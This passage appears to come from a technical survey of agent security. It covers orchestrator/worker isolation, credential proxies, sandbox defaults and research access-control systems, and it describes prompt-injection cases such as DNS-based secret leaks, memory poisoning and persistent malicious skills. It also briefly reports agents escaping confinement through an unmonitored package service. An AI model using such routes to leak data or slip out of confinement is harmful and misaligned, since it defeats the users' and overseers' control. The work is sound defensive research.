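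The design splits the server into a privileged monitor and an unprivileged child. The child handles all the network data. Until the user has logged in, it runs under an otherwise unused account and can see only an empty folder. When it needs something privileged, it sends the monitor a request.

For example, the server has to prove its identity during a login by signing data with a private key. The child sends the data to the monitor and gets a signature back, but never receives the key. The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed. At first it accepts only two kinds of request, both concerning the exchange of encryption keys. After this, it accepts only a request to check the user's name, and then requests to check a password or other proof of identity. If the child sends an invalid request, the monitor shuts down.

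Splitting OpenSSH this way took changes to about 950 of its 44,000 lines of code, plus about 3,000 new lines. Afterwards, two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special privileges. A login over a compressed connection took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, a difference smaller than the measurement error. The split would have limited the damage from several serious flaws, including some that nobody knew about when the researchers built it. One was in a compression library, where an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found it.

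In an agent system, the worker corresponds to the child and the orchestrator to the monitor. But an SSH login follows a fixed sequence, so the requests to expect are known in advance, while an agent's next step depends on the task and on what it has just read.

The orchestrator also acts on the replies of a model that has read the worker's output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as untrusted. It compares the model's tool calls to the requests a hostile program sends to an operating system, which must handle any request safely. On this view, only the ordinary code that checks and carries out tool calls corresponds to the monitor.

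Provos and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who controlled the child process could still open network connections, use up the machine's resources or attack the monitor through its interface. Miller's *sandbox pre-auth privsep child* (2011) later proposed also running OpenSSH's child in an operating-system sandbox, because a compromised child could still make connections and attack the kernel. Agents likewise need to separate their components and limit what the untrusted one can do.

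### Separate systems, networks and files

The most basic rule is that the orchestrator and worker never share a container. If they do, code in the worker can read the orchestrator's keys without attacking anything. Pasquini and colleagues found no fundamental reason why the orchestrator can't run directly on the host, but they prefer to give it its own container, so that an attacker who gets from the worker to the orchestrator faces another barrier before reaching the host.

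The orchestrator and worker also need separate networks, connected only through the ports they use to exchange commands and results. This stops attacks like the one on AIRecon, in which the worker could reach the orchestrator's chat interface. Pasquini and colleagues consider network separation mandatory when the orchestrator runs on the host.

A worker that shares no folders with a more trusted program cannot change the files that program will load, but someone then has to build another way to move results out of the worker.

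#### No secrets in the worker

Developers should treat everything in the worker as public. If a tool needs a password or key, the worker sends its request to a proxy outside the worker, which adds the credential and forwards the request. OpenSSH's child process gets signatures in much the same way.

OpenAI warns that a secrets manager doesn't provide this protection if the application copies the secret into the worker's environment, where generated code can read it. Anthropic also cautions that giving the worker a weaker credential relies on assumptions about what a model can't do with it, which may fail as models improve.

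A proxy prevents credential theft but not credential misuse. An attacker who controls the worker can keep sending requests through the proxy, which then becomes a confused deputy. The proxy therefore has to restrict where requests may go and what they may do.

The rule is also hard to follow when the task involves confidential material. A coding agent can't work on unpublished source code unless its worker has access to that code. The main protection is then to limit where the worker can send data.

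#### Does separation make agents slower?

Moving the orchestrator out of the container can reduce delay. When Anthropic did this for its hosted agents, the median wait for a model's first word fell by roughly 60 percent, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by over 90 percent. Previously, every session had to wait for a container, even if it never used one. Now the orchestrator starts a container only when the model calls for it. Separation can also add delay and upkeep, because there are more components to start, connect and repair.

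The change also made maintenance easier. In the old design, a session was lost if its container failed, and engineers couldn't easily investigate a stuck session because its container often held user data. Now the orchestrator treats a dead container as a failed tool call and can start a new container.

These gains came from starting containers on demand and storing the session elsewhere. Someone who now runs an agent directly on a laptop, without a container, would see some extra delay. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture adds complexity, and they present it as a design without testing a working version.

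### What may cross the boundary

The orchestrator and worker still have to communicate. Pasquini and colleagues argue that a penetration-testing agent needs only two channels, one for commands and their output and one for finished files. Developers should have a specific reason for adding another channel.

#### The command channel

The orchestrator sends the worker a command and receives its output, any error messages, and details such as whether it succeeded. When the worker has a general-purpose shell, the command can be arbitrary text, because only the worker interprets it.

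Any command for a program on the host should consist of a named operation and separate, typed arguments. The orchestrator checks each argument and passes them to the program as a list, without using a shell. This prevents command-line flaws like AppAgent's. However, developers have to define each operation in advance, and the agent can't use any they left out.

The orchestrator should treat the output an agent returns as plain data, and should keep a record of that output's source when saving it, summarising it or passing it to another agent.

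Christodorescu and colleagues compare this record with how browsers handle scripts. A browser can usually identify the address a script came from, and a website's owner can specify which sources the site may load scripts from. An agent has no equally reliable way to tell where an instruction came from. Provenance records kept by ordinary code supply some of that information, but they don't show which source influenced a reply that drew on several.

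#### The artifact channel

Finished files move one way into an isolated folder instead of through shared folders. Pasquini and colleagues consider it especially important to inspect these files if the agent writes skills or plugins that the orchestrator might later load.

The orchestrator has to control where each file goes. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, applies a similar rule when a developer lists the files a sandbox should start with. Their paths must be relative to the workspace and can't lead out of it. OpenAI also advises developers to review files before moving them out of the sandbox.

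#### Tools and control interfaces

Each tool that runs in the orchestrator gives the model, and anyone who has fooled it, a way to act with the orchestrator's authority. Pasquini and colleagues recommend moving as much computation as possible to the worker. Some work, such as starting new workers, has to stay with the orchestrator. Any tools that remain there should be simple and able to do little damage, which follows the principle of keeping protective code small.

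The interface that the user controls the agent with should require a secret that the worker doesn't have. Separate networks should already prevent the worker from reaching this interface, but the secret adds a second barrier and also protects against other programs on the host.

### Limits the agent cannot change

The audited penetration-testing agents checked the model's tool calls, which didn't restrict code already running in the worker. Pasquini and colleagues propose three conditions for effective limits:

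- The operating system enforces them while code runs.
- They apply inside the worker, to everything it does.
- Only the user can change them or approve a change that the model suggests.

A check on a tool call covers the command but may miss what a script does after the command starts it. The operating system can check each file the script opens and each connection it makes.

The researchers route all the worker's network traffic through a proxy outside the worker. The proxy enforces a list of permitted or forbidden addresses, which the orchestrator stores where the worker can't alter it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code that shows why the proxy should handle all traffic. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it allowed a common network diagnostic tool without asking. Hidden instructions got the agent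 to leak secrets in the tool's name lookups, which are requests for a website's numerical address. If the proxy also controls name lookups, nobody has to predict which commands can use the network.

An attacker may still be able to read data sent to permitted addresses. The same paper analyses eleven attacks on real agents and finds that all involved information flowing where it shouldn't, and six also involved excessive privileges. Reducing privileges is therefore not enough if an agent can read private data and communicate with outsiders.

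Pasquini and colleagues see little benefit in detailed rules about which commands or files the agent may use inside the worker. They regard the worker as disposable because it holds no secrets and the operator resets it after each job. That is reasonable for penetration testing but less so for a coding agent that works on the user's only copy of a project. In that case, a rule against deleting files could prevent a serious loss that protecting the host would not.

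#### Coding agents and executable files

Pillar recommends treating project settings that can start programs as sensitive and requiring the user's approval when an agent changes them. In effect, developers would review these settings the way they review code.

Coding agents exist to change files that developers will run, so a complete ban on writing such files would make the agents useless. Designers therefore have to distinguish between files that run automatically and ordinary source code when deciding what to protect.

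The agent could also work on its own copy of the project and run tests in the worker. The orchestrator would then list the changes for the user to review, starting with any to build files or automatic tasks. Edits would no longer appear immediately in the open project, and the user could still miss malicious code in the review. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that any form of isolation with a writable project folder leaves this risk.

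#### Approval prompts tire people

If an agent asks for permission every few minutes, people may stop reading the prompts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats human error as a design concern because a user may approve a malicious action without understanding it.

One remedy is to let the agent work freely inside a restricted environment and ask only when it needs to leave, so the user makes fewer but more important decisions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that the company takes this approach for its own staff, so that everyday actions proceed without interruption and riskier ones stop for review. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* likewise reports that sandboxed commands need fewer prompts.

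Codex can also have a separate reviewer agent, instead of a person, review requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI stresses that this changes only who reviews the request and doesn't give the agent more writable folders, turn on network access or weaken the protection of sensitive paths. Vaughan (2026) adds in *Codex CLI Permission Profiles* that Codex denies the request if the reviewer doesn't respond in time, a fail-safe default.

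The reviewer is still a model, so an attacker can try to fool it too. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a check correctly refuses access 99 percent of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1 percent.

A model reviewer can reduce the number of prompts people see, but developers shouldn't rely on it as the only barrier between the worker and the host.

### Small workers for special privileges

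Some tools need privileges that would be dangerous to give the main worker. A port scanner, which finds the network services running on a machine, needs low-level network access to use all its features. If developers give that access to the whole worker, any code an attacker runs there gets it too.

Pasquini and colleagues propose running the scanner in a separate container with only the extra permissions it needs. The model can't run commands in this container. It can only set the scanner's target and some common options. The interface omits the scanner's option for running scripts, which an attacker could use to run code with the extra permissions. The container's traffic goes through the same proxy as the main worker's.

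Someone has to write and maintain an interface like this for each privileged tool, and the model loses access to rarely used options. The work should be manageable because most tools need no special privileges and developers know in advance which ones do.

### A phone agent rebuilt on these rules

Suppose a developer wants to redesign an agent like AppAgent, whose orchestrator and debug bridge both run on the user's computer. The design below illustrates how to combine the rules with fixes from the study of five phone agents. The study didn't test this design.

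The main change is to put a small virtual machine, the bridge worker, between the computer and the phone. It runs Android Debug Bridge (ADB) and the code that draws numbered boxes on screenshots, and it holds the key that the phone accepts for debugging. It has no other credentials, no shared folders and no network connection except a channel that the orchestrator opens. Because USB access to the phone is a special privilege, the bridge worker offers only a few fixed operations and never runs code that the model wrote.

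The orchestrator stays on the host with the model key, the task history and the rules. These are the channels:

| Channel | What crosses it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| User to orchestrator | Tasks and approvals | A secret that neither the phone nor the bridge worker has |
| Orchestrator to bridge worker | An operation such as tap, swipe, type or take a screenshot | Typed arguments with limits on range and length |
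| Bridge worker to phone | ADB commands | No shell on the computer's side, and encoded text for the phone's shell |
| Phone to bridge worker | Screenshots, descriptions of the screen and requested files | Limits on size and time |
| Bridge worker to orchestrator | A labelled image, element numbers and a status code | A strict format, and no decoding of the image on the host |
| Bridge worker to isolated folder | One requested file at a time | A name and location that the orchestrator chooses |
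| Orchestrator to model | The task, earlier steps and the latest screen | Screen content marked as tool output |
| Phone to internet | The apps' own traffic | A separate network with no route to the host |

The orchestrator checks the image file's size and forwards the file to the model's provider. It doesn't decode the image, because image decoders can have flaws. The bridge worker does the riskier job of opening the image and drawing the boxes.

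#### Following an attack through the design

The user asks for a train time from Tokyo to Osaka. A malicious app puts hostile text on the screen, and the model copies it exactly into a request to type. The orchestrator checks the text's length and sends it as a single argument. The bridge worker starts ADB without a shell and encodes the text for the phone.

No program on the host interprets any of the text as a command. If the encoding has a bug, the text might run as a command on the phone. An ordinary app would then gain the debug bridge's greater privileges, but the attacker would still be confined to the phone.

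An attacker who controls the whole phone and finds a new flaw in ADB can take over the bridge worker, which holds a debugging key for a phone they already control. To reach the host, they would also have to break the virtual machine's isolation or find a flaw in the small amount of orchestrator code that reads the bridge worker's replies.

A smaller redesign would keep ADB on the host but start it without a shell. This takes little work and fixes the known command flaw, but a new flaw in ADB would again expose the host. The full redesign is more worthwhile for people who test unknown apps or connect to phones that others control.

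#### What a compromised phone could still do

Even in the full design, an attacker who controlled the phone could:

- show the model false screens, so that the agent reports a payment or message that never went through
- read everything the agent types and use any account signed in on the phone
- get the model to reveal details of the task by asking for them in a form
- waste paid model calls by never letting the task finish
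- influence the agent's closing message, for example to persuade the user to install something on the computer

The orchestrator can limit the number of steps and ask the user to confirm purchases on the computer's screen. But the confirmation shows only what the agent intends to do, and the phone could pay someone else. Spending limits set with the bank would still apply. Giving the agent its own accounts, with little money or private data in them, also reduces the possible harm. None of these measures makes the phone's reports reliable, so the user has to check important results on another device.

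### Memory is still a way back in

Resetting the phone or replacing the worker doesn't remove hostile text that the orchestrator has saved. Pasquini and colleagues call it soft persistence when an attacker leaves instructions where the agent will read them again, such as in its memory or a skill. The instructions take effect only if the model follows them in a later session.

In RedAmon, the worker could reach the service that creates skills and held a key that the service accepted. The service enabled new skills automatically and didn't check who owned them. The platform then included each skill's description in the prompt that classified every user request, and it could add the full text to the system prompt. Because the platform stored skills in a database, a malicious skill remained after the operator rebuilt the worker. Under the rules above, the worker would have neither the key nor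 access to the service, and the user would have to approve new skills.

Approval works for skills because agents create them rarely. Agents save memories much more often, so asking about each one would soon tire the user. Saving them without a check is risky, though. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a hostile document or website could get the app to save instructions in its memory, which it treated as the user's own preferences. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

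Pasquini and colleagues know of no automated method that can reliably replace human judgement here, so they recommend sharing as little memory as possible between jobs. STRIX, for which their feature table lists no memory between sessions, was the only one of the twelve agents in which they found no reliable way to keep control after a reset. One example isn't enough to establish the cause, and two other agents without such memory had other routes to persistence. The drawback of the rule is that users have to repeat their preferences and agents have to rediscover facts about a project.

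Saved workspaces can cause the same problem. OpenAI's Agents SDK can start a new sandbox from a snapshot of an earlier sandbox's files. If the agent had already read hostile content when the developer saved the snapshot, the new sandbox may begin with altered files. Starting from a snapshot saved before the agent read anything untrusted avoids this but loses the work done since.

### Where current scaffolds place the boundary

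Scaffolds from Anthropic and OpenAI follow these rules to different degrees. In the table, "inside" means inside the isolated environment where the agent's commands run.

| Scaffold | Where the orchestrator runs | What else is inside | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hosted agents | Outside, on Anthropic's servers | Generated code and working files | Session log and credential vault |
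| OpenAI's Agents SDK, recommended layout | Outside, in the developer's own systems | Commands, files and temporary services | Approvals, audit logs and recovery data |
| Claude Code with its built-in sandbox | Outside, on the user's computer | Shell commands and the programs they start | File tools, hooks and outside tool servers |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's sandbox runtime | Inside, on the user's computer | File tools, hooks and tool servers | Other programs on the computer |
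| Claude Code in a cloud session | Inside, in Anthropic's virtual machine | The whole operating system | The user's GitHub token |
| Codex on the user's computer | Outside, on the user's computer | Shell commands | Outside tool servers |

#### Hosted agents and toolkits

The two systems at the top come closest to the architecture that Pasquini and colleagues propose. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* starts from a similar assumption, that developers should expect attempts at prompt injection and data theft.

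These systems don't fully follow the rule against secrets in the worker. The SDK lets developers put narrow credentials in the sandbox. Anthropic sets up each code repository with an access token when the container starts, so that the agent can upload changes without handling the token. Code in the container therefore seems at least able to use the token's access to that repository. Claude Code's cloud sessions keep the GitHub token in a proxy outside the virtual machine and issue more limited credentials inside it.

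#### Claude Code on the user's computer

Claude Code's built-in sandbox separates shell commands from the orchestrator, but hooks and outside tool servers run with the user's full access. Its sandbox runtime encloses everything, which protects the host better but puts the orchestrator in the same environment as the code it runs. Anthropic notes that users can combine the two approaches by running the built-in sandbox inside a container or virtual machine. An attacker must then get past one barrier to reach the orchestrator and another to reach the host, as Pasquini and colleagues recommend.

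Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default. According to Anthropic, if a user turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user has set it to stop. This breaks the principle of fail-safe defaults. The model can also try to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, a person, a rule or another model decides whether to allow it, but in the most permissive mode the command runs without review. Users can turn off these reruns.

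Other defaults are stricter. A downloaded project can't switch off the sandbox's limits on files. The runtime blocks network access if it finds no settings file, and won't start if the file is invalid.

The runtime also protects several files that can start programs, including Git hooks. On macOS, it checks each write as it happens. On Linux, it builds the list of protected paths once, at launch, and doesn't reliably cover files or repositories that the agent creates later. Anthropic advises users to review these after the agent has worked unattended. Claude Code's earlier flaw with a missing settings file had a similar cause, which gives Linux users good reason to follow this advice.

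#### Codex

By default, Codex lets commands write in the project but not use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Vaughan lists the folders that stay read-only within a writable project: those holding the settings of Codex and other agents, and Git's metadata, even if the project points to it in another location. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* also makes the settings for development containers read-only and blocks access to files that commonly hold passwords. These rules treat some configuration as code, but each list protects only the paths someone thought to include.

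Codex always asks for approval before using an outside tool that its author has labeled destructive. A malicious or carelessly written tool may lack the label, so the user or administrator also has to decide which tools to connect and what each one can access.

#### Open-source penetration-testing agents

These agents differ more in what they let the worker do. STRIX gives its container two extra network permissions and a way to contact the host, while PentestAgent can run its container in privileged mode. STRIX is the more restrictive of the two, but even it could confine its extra permissions to a separate worker.

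## How well do access-control systems for agents enforce the boundary?

Separate containers, networks and folders limit what a compromised worker can reach. The orchestrator must also decide whether to take the actions available to it, such as sending an email or changing a file, and the right decision depends on the task and what the agent has read. Several research systems make that decision in ordinary code outside the model.

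### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted and has a reference monitor check each tool call against a policy before allowing it to run. This works only if every action passes through the monitor and the model can't alter the monitor.

The paper gives two reasons for not leaving the decision to the model. A request in ordinary language can be ambiguous, so the model may misjudge what the user authorised. The model may also refuse an action in one run and carry it out in another. A second model used as the monitor has the same weaknesses.

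A written policy is also easier to improve safely than a model. If developers narrow the set of permitted actions and enforcement still works, everything already forbidden stays forbidden, which retraining a model doesn't guarantee.

One objection is that capable agents will break out of whatever confines them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The paper attributes this escape to a shared package service that could make internet requests on the agents' behalf and that no monitor fully covered. On this view, the principle was sound but incompletely implemented. That explains the incident, but almost any escape could be explained this way afterwards. The argument's usefulness depends on how fully people can implement the principle in real systems.

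### Labels on tools and agents

SEAgent, the framework that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, uses mandatory access control, which means that the agents can't opt out of the rules. It aims to block actions that the user's task doesn't need. Every tool gets five labels:

- whether it acts on local data, an external service or a physical device
- whether it reads, writes or executes
- how sensitive the operation is
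- whether its results are trusted or unfiltered
- whether its results are general or personal

Agents and databases also have labels for trust, and databases have one for privacy. None of the labels change while the agents run.

SEAgent builds a graph of each round of work, with an arrow for every message, tool call and result. A policy specifies a path through this graph, a condition on the labels along it, and whether to allow, deny or ask the user. For example, one policy denies a sensitive write if unfiltered external content appears earlier on the path. SEAgent checks the graph before each tool call. In the smart-lock attack, the path ran from an unverified search agent through the trusted lock agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent blocked the call.

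SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches. This makes it easier to add to an existing system, but leaves open any attack path that the policies overlook.

The researchers tested SEAgent on two collections of planted attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo:

| Test | Attack success without a defence | With SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, harmful actions | 7–22% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43–46% | 0% |
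| InjecAgent, poisoned databases | 50–80% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 39% | 0% |

A different benchmark, API-Bank, measured usefulness on 214 ordinary tasks. SEAgent did slightly better than an unprotected agent on tasks with one tool or at least three, but worse on those with two (71 percent correct, compared with 79 percent for the unprotected agent). It wrongly blocked two tasks. In a second comparison, SEAgent used its memory component, which selects what to carry over between rounds. It got 50 percent of two-tool tasks right, while the unprotected agent got 74 percent. Single-tool tasks took SEAgent 5.8 seconds on average and the unprotected agent 1.8 seconds. The policy checks took only 3 to 6 milliseconds in a separate test.

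The security and usefulness results come from different benchmarks, so they don't show how much legitimate work SEAgent blocks while stopping every attack. If a user asked an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, the policy against sensitive writes would deny this payment along with a fraudulent one. The results also depend on correct labels, which a model proposed and people then checked.

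### When a file's name comes to mean another file

Suppose a policy lets an agent read a certificate but not a password file. The agent could replace the certificate with a symbolic link to the password file. Its request would still name the certificate, but the operating system would open the password file. Checking where the link leads doesn't fully solve this, because the agent might change the link after the check but before the file opens.

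In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) finds the same gap in many attacks on coding agents, including those that used a renamed Git folder or an unchecked option of an approved command. Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), bases its decision on the actual file, program or address that an operation will use.

ZTAC puts the whole agent, including the orchestrator's loop, in a sandbox called a cell. The cell can't read file contents in the project, start other programs or use the network. It has to send a signed request to a broker, a trusted program outside the cell. To read a file, the broker:

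1. checks the signature and rejects repeated requests
2. follows any links to the real file and notes the number that identifies it on the disk
3. applies the policy to that file and, if necessary, asks a person to approve the request, showing the file's real name
4. opens the file without following any links and checks that the number still matches

An approval covers one use of one file and expires after ten minutes. When the broker starts a program, it generates a sandbox from the same policy, so a script can't read a file that the agent would need approval to read.

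Commey ran 74 scripted attacks and a set of ordinary tasks against five setups:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for review | Single operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| List of permitted tools | 66 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| List plus a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| ZTAC's broker without the cell | 12 | 13 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |
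| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

The attacks included reconstructions of ten public incidents, among them the Docker socket and Python environment flaws. ZTAC blocked seven of these and held three for review. The two attacks that succeeded, neither of which was a reconstruction, sent a disguised secret to a permitted address. ZTAC searches outgoing data for known types of secret but can't recognise every way of encoding one.

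A basic request took 4 milliseconds, and starting a program took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than without ZTAC. Few users would notice these delays, but three workflows failed: creating a Python environment, running a build that starts another program, and using a common form of Git commit. Many real builds start other programs, so ZTAC would need to relax its restriction on this before most developers could use it.

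The tests used one small Python project on a Mac and no real agent. The command sandbox in the comparison imitated commercial products, so the 56 successful attacks don't measure the security of any particular product.

Commey also found eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of them gaps between a name and the object it refers to. In one, a reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link, a script then pointed the link at a password file, and the approval still worked. Tying approvals to the file itself fixed this. Commey reports that extending the tests kept revealing new aliases, so the 2 of 74 result covers only known tricks and doesn't predict how ZTAC would do against new ones.

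### Tracking where information came from

ZTAC can't detect whether an outgoing message contains a secret, because it doesn't track data after the agent has read it. Information-flow control tracks data by labeling it and passing the labels on to anything derived from it.

CaMeL combines such labels with two separate models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how a planning model turns the user's request into a short program. A quarantined model with no tools then extracts values from emails or web pages, and each value is labeled with its sources and permitted readers. Planted text can change a value but can't add a step to the program.

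The attack that replaced the daughter's ID with a stranger's worked by changing a value. A policy that accepts only trusted IDs would stop it, but would also reject the daughter's real ID, which came in the same kind of message.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduced, hides untrusted results in variables. The planning model can look inside a variable, but everything it does afterwards then counts as influenced by untrusted data. If the agent derives z from x and y, then

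readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

and z is trusted only if x and y both are. If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carl another, only Ben may read a summary of both. FIDES allows a message if the agent decided to send it before untrusted data influenced it, or if every recipient may already read the contents. Other consequential actions require a trusted decision and, where the policy says so, trusted arguments.

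*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a weakness of this approach called label explosion. Nobody can yet tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the output has to inherit the labels of everything the model read. Over time, nearly all the data is labeled untrusted and almost nobody is allowed to read it.

#### The latest results

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) extends FIDES into an agent called Prudentia. Its planning model is given the policies and can ask the user to endorse a piece of data, meaning to declare it trusted. If an untrusted email contains ten errands, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but the user then has to spot any harmful errand among the ten.

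The researchers measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without asking a person for approval. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Same agent with information-flow labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

No attacks succeeded, but this assumes a person would reject every malicious action they were asked to approve. In WASP, a test on simulated websites, attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and site. Prudentia stopped all of them without asking for approval. However, the tasks only involved commenting or voting on a post, so the agent never needed to act on what a stranger had written.

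CaMeL did less well in a later test in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. Without policy checks, it completed 67 and 71 percent of tasks when nobody was attacking. With the checks, it completed 37.5 percent with either model, and no attack succeeded in the runs that finished. These figures are imprecise because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL's drawbacks will shrink as models get better at planning and coding, but better planning can't complete a task that the policy forbids. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simpler defences in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026).

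Garby and colleagues built an agent that can endorse chosen data in its program before it reads anything untrusted. It completed 65 to 75 percent of the banking tasks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attempts. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish a real bill from a false one if the user wants the agent to pay whatever bill is in the file.

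They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, when a program fails, CaMeL restarts it from ordinary code that carries no labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret bit by bit. Their own agent runs the retry loop inside the tracked language, and they have a machine-checked proof that the tracking is sound.

### What each system covers

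None of these studies tested all four ways a worker's data can gain authority, so each system's coverage in the table below is inferred from its design.

| Channel | SEAgent | ZTAC | CaMeL and FIDES | Model trained to resist injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug bridge | Can deny a call, but trusts the tool's code | Has no operation for a bridge | Can keep untrusted text out of a call, but trust the tool's code | May still copy hostile text into a form |
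| Tool output | Denies sensitive calls that follow untrusted content | Doesn't prevent persuasion, but limits the damage | Stop untrusted content from triggering sensitive calls | Obeys fewer planted instructions |
| Shared files | Checks the write but not later use | Blocks or holds writes to listed files | Check the write but not later use | May refuse to write the file |
| Code execution | Checks only the call that starts the code | Limits the code's files, programs and network | Check only the call that starts the code | Has no effect once the code runs |

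SEAgent, CaMeL and FIDES can miss attacks that exploit bugs in the orchestrator's own parsers. In AppAgent, a permitted request to type text ran as a command on the computer, so a monitor that allowed typing would have let it through. LangChain's flaws could take effect while it loaded saved data, before there was any tool call to check. Developers still have to fix such bugs in the code.

ZTAC gives more protection here because the orchestrator's loop runs inside the cell. An attacker who exploited a parser bug there would still need the broker's permission to reach a file. But the broker also contains parsers. One of Commey's eight flaws let part of a file name act as a rule in the sandbox's configuration, which widened the sandbox. Escaping the name fixed this. The trusted code is at least short enough to review, at about 3,200 lines excluding outside libraries.

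Programs on the host are harder to cover. When a code editor runs a startup task the day after an agent wrote it, SEAgent, FIDES and ZTAC don't check that action. ZTAC holds writes to files that known programs run automatically, but someone has to add a rule for each new kind of file. Even a complete set of rules would not cover code that the user means to run, which still needs review.

### Who writes the policy for an open-ended request?

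All these systems need a policy that matches what the user wants. A fixed policy can't always do this, because the same action may be right for one task and wrong for another. Sending money is appropriate if the user asks the agent to refund whoever paid them last week, but not if they ask it to summarize their inbox.

The policy may also have to change partway through a task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a bug report, saying that the work is done. The agent needs access to that report and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent no longer needs to post comments, but it has read text from strangers. Starting again with an empty context is safe but discards useful information. If the model revises the policy with that text still in its context, the strangers could influence the new policy.

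*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem. A separate model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent reads anything else. For the refund, the policy can require the agent to read the transactions first, then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount listed in them.

To test these policies, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy left any route to the attacker's goal. This is a more demanding test than counting how often a model falls for planted text. The policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of attacks on AgentDojo and 62 to 85 percent on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. The agent's success rate stayed within a few percent of an unrestricted agent's.

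Vague requests remain a problem. If a user asks an agent to complete everything on a to-do list, Sapien leaves part of the policy blank and fills it in after the agent reads the list. Anyone who can edit the list can presumably influence what the agent may do. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request leads to a broad policy that may permit harmful actions.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) takes a different approach but has the same limit. Its agent accepts a value from an untrusted part of the screen only if ordinary code matches it to an expected value. If the task is to follow the instructions on the screen, there is nothing to compare them with, so the system checks before it starts whether the request is specific enough.

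Even a precise access requirement can be translated into an incorrect policy. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) had a model turn written access requirements into formal policies. When a program checked each draft and sent errors back for repair, 89 percent of 200 policies were equivalent to the correct version, compared with 66 percent when the model wrote them directly. The remaining errors matter because a policy can look correct and still grant access that nobody approved.

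Surapani and colleagues suggest either showing users a proposed policy that they can approve or narrow, or preparing templates for common tasks. Reviewing a policy takes users' time and depends on their noticing mistakes, while templates help only with tasks that someone foresaw. A third option would be a method for translating requests with provable guarantees, but none exists yet.

### The case for also training models

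A model that ignores planted instructions would help when the policy is too broad. It might also notice that a bill looks false, which labels can't show, and it can do this without asking the user for anything.

Recent models have improved, but determined attackers still get through. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested seven models on 100 simulated tasks. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker could see how each attempt failed and try again. These are the shares of tasks on which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker:

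| Model | Within 150 attempts | Within the full budget of up to 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted weaker attackers through 150 attempts on nearly every task. It was also the strongest attacker, so progress that makes a model harder to attack can also make it better at attacking others. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attacked runs and concluded that greater capability doesn't guarantee resistance.

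The failure rates in Kurakin and colleagues' test measure how often attackers got the model to make an irrelevant tool call, usually a harmless one. A model might do that but refuse to steal a password, so these aren't rates of harm. The researchers also turned off the Gemini models' external defences. On the other hand, an attacker who targets a public product can practise on their own account, so hundreds of attempts are realistic.

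Older tests use a fixed set of attacks, so they provide little evidence about attackers who adapt. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method and claims resistance only to fixed attacks. It also reports an adaptive attack that made no progress against most of the models, but does not count this as evidence of resistance because the attack method itself may have failed.

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on training alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that training can greatly reduce successful attacks, and supports using models to interpret requests and plan. The remaining disagreement is over whether the model or ordinary code should have the final say. The case for code is strong for access to the host, because a monitor can block a forbidden action however persuasive the text that led to it. When an agent pays someone named in a file, code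 can enforce a spending limit or a list of approved payees, but within those limits the user still depends on the model's judgement.
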